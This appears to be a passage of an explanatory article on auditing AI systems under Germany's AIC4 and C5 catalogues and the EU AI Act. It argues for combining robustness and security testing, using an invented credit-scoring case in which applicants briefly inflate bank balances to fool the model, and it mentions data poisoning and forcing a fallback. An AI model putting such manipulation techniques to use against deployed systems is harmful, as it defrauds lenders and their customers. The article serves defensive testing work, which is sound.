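There is no official count of AIC4 audits. The scheme is voluntary, there is no certificate, and auditors don't report their work to the BSI. One audited provider is Cognigy, which says in *Explainable AI* that its customer-service platform is AIC4-audited. KPMG still offers help with AIC4. C5 is clearly better established, since an older BSI page already reports more than a dozen attestations and C5 is now mandatory for healthcare providers.

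AIC4 has had some influence on other frameworks. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, compared the 247 controls in its own AI catalogue with several other frameworks. It found no gap between AIC4 and 210 of the controls. The figure was 145 for ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard, and 50 for the EU's AI Act. This overlap shows that the documents address similar topics, but it is not evidence that anyone has tested more models.

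The BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly. It did update C5 on 7 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The new edition has 168 criteria, including some on inventories of software components, and applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027. AIC4 dates from 2021, so a provider that orders both audits after that date in 2027 will have its models checked against older criteria than its servers.

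The BSI has since worked on narrower catalogues, including one on generative AI in public administration and a draft on training data. The draft defines ten quality criteria and links them to 143 metrics and methods, according to heise online's *Data quality*.

The BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) is the closest to a practical successor, though only for one sector. It suggests methods and tools for technical tests and document checks, and describes how to apply them. The BSI published it in English because it is aimed at banks and insurers throughout the EU. According to *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, by the security firm usd AG, it covers robustness, data quality and IT security together and calls for regular audits. It is roughly the kind of sector document that Tamponi and colleagues want.

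BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, takes a similar approach. Its non-binding guide to the IT risks of AI, *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), has chapters on testing, operation, retirement and cybersecurity. According to an article on Mondaq, the guide's main message is that firms should make AI part of their existing IT governance and testing.

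### Sixty-six checks, of which thirteen are tests

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) provides a wider list of checks. It divides the Act's obligations into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and matches these with 66 checks. Each check is a control or a test, and applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes, the final product or a combination of these.

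Only 13 of the 66 are tests. Five of those come under technical robustness and safety, which in this scheme includes resistance to attack:

| Method | What the assessor looks for | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Trials with extreme loads or unusual cases | Robustness |
| Drift detection | Monitoring of changes in the data | Robustness |
| Fault injection | Failures that engineers cause on purpose in realistic conditions | Robustness and availability |
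| Red teaming | Adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities | Security |
| Calibration | Confidence scores that match actual performance | Robustness |

The same requirement has two controls: backup components and a way to hand over to a human. Encryption and access rights come under data governance instead.

Red teaming is the only test of attacks on the list, and Buscemi and colleagues assign it to processes and the final product, not to data or the model. An assessor could mark it as done without anyone having looked for poisoned training data, which Article 15 mentions by name. AIC4 is less specific about methods but requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks from the start. Neither the list nor AIC4 sets a pass mark. Buscemi and colleagues would have the assessor examine whether red teaming takes place, which is much easier to establish than whether the system withstood it.

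They tried the list on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside connected vehicles. Engineers had already tested basic versions of the model under heavy simulated traffic and the system with artificial attacks. The plan for drift is to watch for changes in network traffic, for instance after a firmware update, and then retrain or review the model. If the model fails or its confidence drops, the system should fall back on simpler rules or human supervision.

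The Scania case shows why security and robustness tests need to be combined. A firmware update that closes a security hole can cause drift. The fallback to simpler rules is a sensible robustness measure, but an attacker who knew about it might try to lower the model's confidence in order to face only those rules. Neither a test of the fallback under heavy traffic nor an attack test that left out the fallback would reveal this. The published results for Scania also include no fault injection, the only listed method that might have shown what happens during the switch to the fallback.

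### A joint plan from design to retirement

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends building tests, alerts, retraining triggers and reassessment into the software that developers use to train and release models. It also recommends checking selected failures across the data, model, software, infrastructure and human users, because a failure that appears in the model may have started elsewhere.

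The following plan applies these ideas to both kinds of testing. It uses the areas AIC4 covers and the methods Buscemi and colleagues list. The last column gives an event that one team notices and the test the other team should then run.

| Phase | Robustness testing | Security testing | Shared record | Event and the test it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | List expected changes and set limits | List attackers, assets and entry points | Intended use and system diagram | Security finds an input that outsiders control: plan a test of how much the model depends on it |
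| Data collection | Check coverage of users and conditions | Check who can alter data, and plant false records | Source and version of each dataset | The mix of data changes without explanation: look for tampering |
| Training | Compare versions on shifted data | Look for poisoning and tampered libraries | Code, settings and model version | Security removes suspect records: retrain and repeat the robustness tests |
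| Release | Test against every limit, including the fallback | Attack the model and the whole system | Test data, results and open risks | Performance falls sharply under noise: try to cause the fall on purpose |
| Operation | Track inputs, outputs and errors | Watch logs and reports of new attacks | One incident log with times and versions | A drift alarm goes off: check the logs for intruders |
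| Update | Replay old cases and add recent ones | Retest repaired flaws with new attacks | Change log | A security patch goes in: replay stored cases |
| Retirement | Pass on known failures to the next team | Delete weights and cancel passwords | List of what to keep and what to delete | The successor will reuse old data: check the data for tampering first |

Shared records save work and prevent a common mistake. If the robustness team tests version 12 of a model while the security team attacks version 11, nobody knows whether either version would pass both tests, even if both teams get good results.

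Tests triggered by changes shouldn't replace scheduled tests, since some changes go unnoticed. In its guidelines for model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance calls for assessments by people independent of the development team, at least once a year and after every significant change.

### An illustration: a retrained credit-scoring model

Banks already have procedures for checking their models. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) divides them into checks of whether the model's reasoning is sound, whether its results are right, and whether it keeps working over time. The bank and all the figures in this example are invented.

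A bank retrains the model that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. On 10,000 past loans, half of which went unpaid, the old model predicted 78% of outcomes correctly and the new one 81%. The new model passes its accuracy test, and many banks would then release it. This bank first freezes the model and gives its robustness and security teams the same version and the same loans.

The robustness team notices that the new model relies heavily on the applicant's bank balance on the day of the application. The team replaces each balance with the one from two weeks earlier, which for many applicants was before payday instead of after. Nothing else about the applicants changes, but accuracy falls from 81% to 75%. The model fails because the bank had set a limit of 3 percentage points for the drop.

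Under the plan above, this result triggers an attack test. An applicant could borrow €5,000 from a friend, apply the same day and pay it back the next. The security team takes 1,000 applications that the new model rejects, all from people who didn't repay, and adds €5,000 to each balance. The model now approves 310 of them, so the attack success rate is 31%, above the 5% limit.

The accuracy test couldn't have revealed this, because the past applicants had no reason to inflate their balances for a model that didn't exist yet. A penetration test of the bank's servers wouldn't have revealed it either. It is hard to say whether the borrower is an attacker in the AI Act's sense, as it is with the job applicant who fills her CV with favoured phrases, but the bank doesn't have to settle that first if it tests security and robustness together.

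The engineers replace the balance on one day with the average over a year. Borrowing €5,000 for a day now raises the average by only €5,000/365, or about €14. They retrain the model and rerun all the tests. Accuracy is 80%, the two-week shift lowers it by 1 point, and 2% of the altered applications succeed. The new model is 1 point less accurate than the old one, but accidental changes and deliberate manipulation affect it less.

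Meanwhile, a penetration tester finds that several employees share one password to the table of repayment records. Anyone with it could mark unpaid loans as repaid before the next retraining. The access logs show no unexplained changes, so the bank replaces the password and releases the model. If records had been changed, the bank would have had to restore the data, retrain the model and repeat every test, so the security team's finding would have meant more work for the robustness team.

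### Different skills and little evidence of teamwork

One objection to joint testing is that few people can test both security and robustness. Another is that the two fields define their subjects differently. For example, Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, a literature review, considers only risks that involve a deliberate attacker and leaves out reliability.

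There is very little evidence on how often security and machine-learning teams work together. The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* includes interviews with five organisations in insurance, banking and media. Some didn't know that their use of AI brought security risks, and the others recognised the risks but were not fully equipped to handle them. The sample is far too small to represent an industry, and the interviews didn't measure teamwork, but they suggest that a company may lack the knowledge for even one of the two kinds of test.

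However, a joint plan doesn't require anyone to master both fields. In the credit example, the robustness team only had to pass one result to the security team, which only had to know how to use it. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) proposes specialist training, and possibly a new qualification, for auditors who evaluate high-risk AI. It also proposes teaching penetration testers about AI security, which seems quicker than waiting for a new profession to develop.

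### Cost for small firms

Audits take a lot of staff time. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify EmoPy, a free program that recognises emotions in faces. They used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, not AIC4. It gave the work a good structure but was "cumbersome and time-consuming". EmoPy no longer had an active development team, so they had to rely on old documents and a few helpful replies from its developers.

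That trial probably overstates the effort of joint testing, because the Fraunhofer catalogue also covers fairness, transparency and other matters, and an active company could answer an auditor's questions. Pötsch argues for adding AI controls to a company's existing security management instead of building a second system. He proposes four additions to the BSI's general security framework, on governance, data, models and platforms. These are written for organisations that use AI, whereas C5 and AIC4 are for providers.

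A small firm can also rent a model from an audited provider, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the testing it has to do. The BSI warns that an audit report alone doesn't show that a service is robust enough for a particular use, and that customers bear the remaining risk. If money is short, the cheapest parts of the plan are a common version number, a shared incident log and a rule about who calls whom. The firm can reserve expensive attack tests for changes that affect inputs an outsider controls.

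### Secret findings

Security teams have good reason not to disclose unfixed flaws. A dishonest employee could use a shared log that explained how to get a bad loan approved, and a customer who receives an audit report could be an attacker. Robustness results are less dangerous to disclose, and customers need them.

AIC4 requires the provider to describe the extent and limits of the service's robustness, which it can do without publishing the altered inputs. Internally, the shared log can record which version and input are affected and which tests to repeat, while only a few people see the full method. The engineers who repair the model need the details, so the method can't be kept entirely secret from them. If the security team had told them only that "the balance field has a problem", they might have capped the balance at €10,000, and the trick would still have worked for most applicants.

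### Criteria without pass marks

The objection that AIC4 sets no pass marks is harder to answer. The BSI itself considers it an open question how far anyone can audit robustness. Two providers could both receive clean AIC4 reports even if one model loses 2 points under noise and the other loses 20, as long as both disclose the loss. Busy customers may see only that both passed an audit.

Better measurements would help, but current ones are not yet reliable. Fraunhofer HHI's *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021) described the tools and standards for auditing AI as unfinished or not ready for practical use. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still found that many tests of adversarial robustness used mismatched models, unverified software and unequal amounts of computing power, and warned that such tests can create a false sense of security. A single official pass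 mark would make this worse if providers could meet it by choosing a weak attack.

The provider can instead set its own limits in writing before the tests, as the ISO/IEC draft on robustness requires. The auditor can then check when the provider set the limits, how strong the attacks were and whether anyone changed the limits after a failure. *Actionable Meta-Requirements* adds that robustness audits should state how the auditor's access restricts the conclusions. An auditor who saw only the test reports can vouch for less than one who ran new attacks on the model.

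Customers would still have to decide whether a provider's limits suit them, and a small firm may not know how. Until sector catalogues provide typical limits, a provider should publish the measured drop and the attack success rate beside each limit, so customers can at least compare services.
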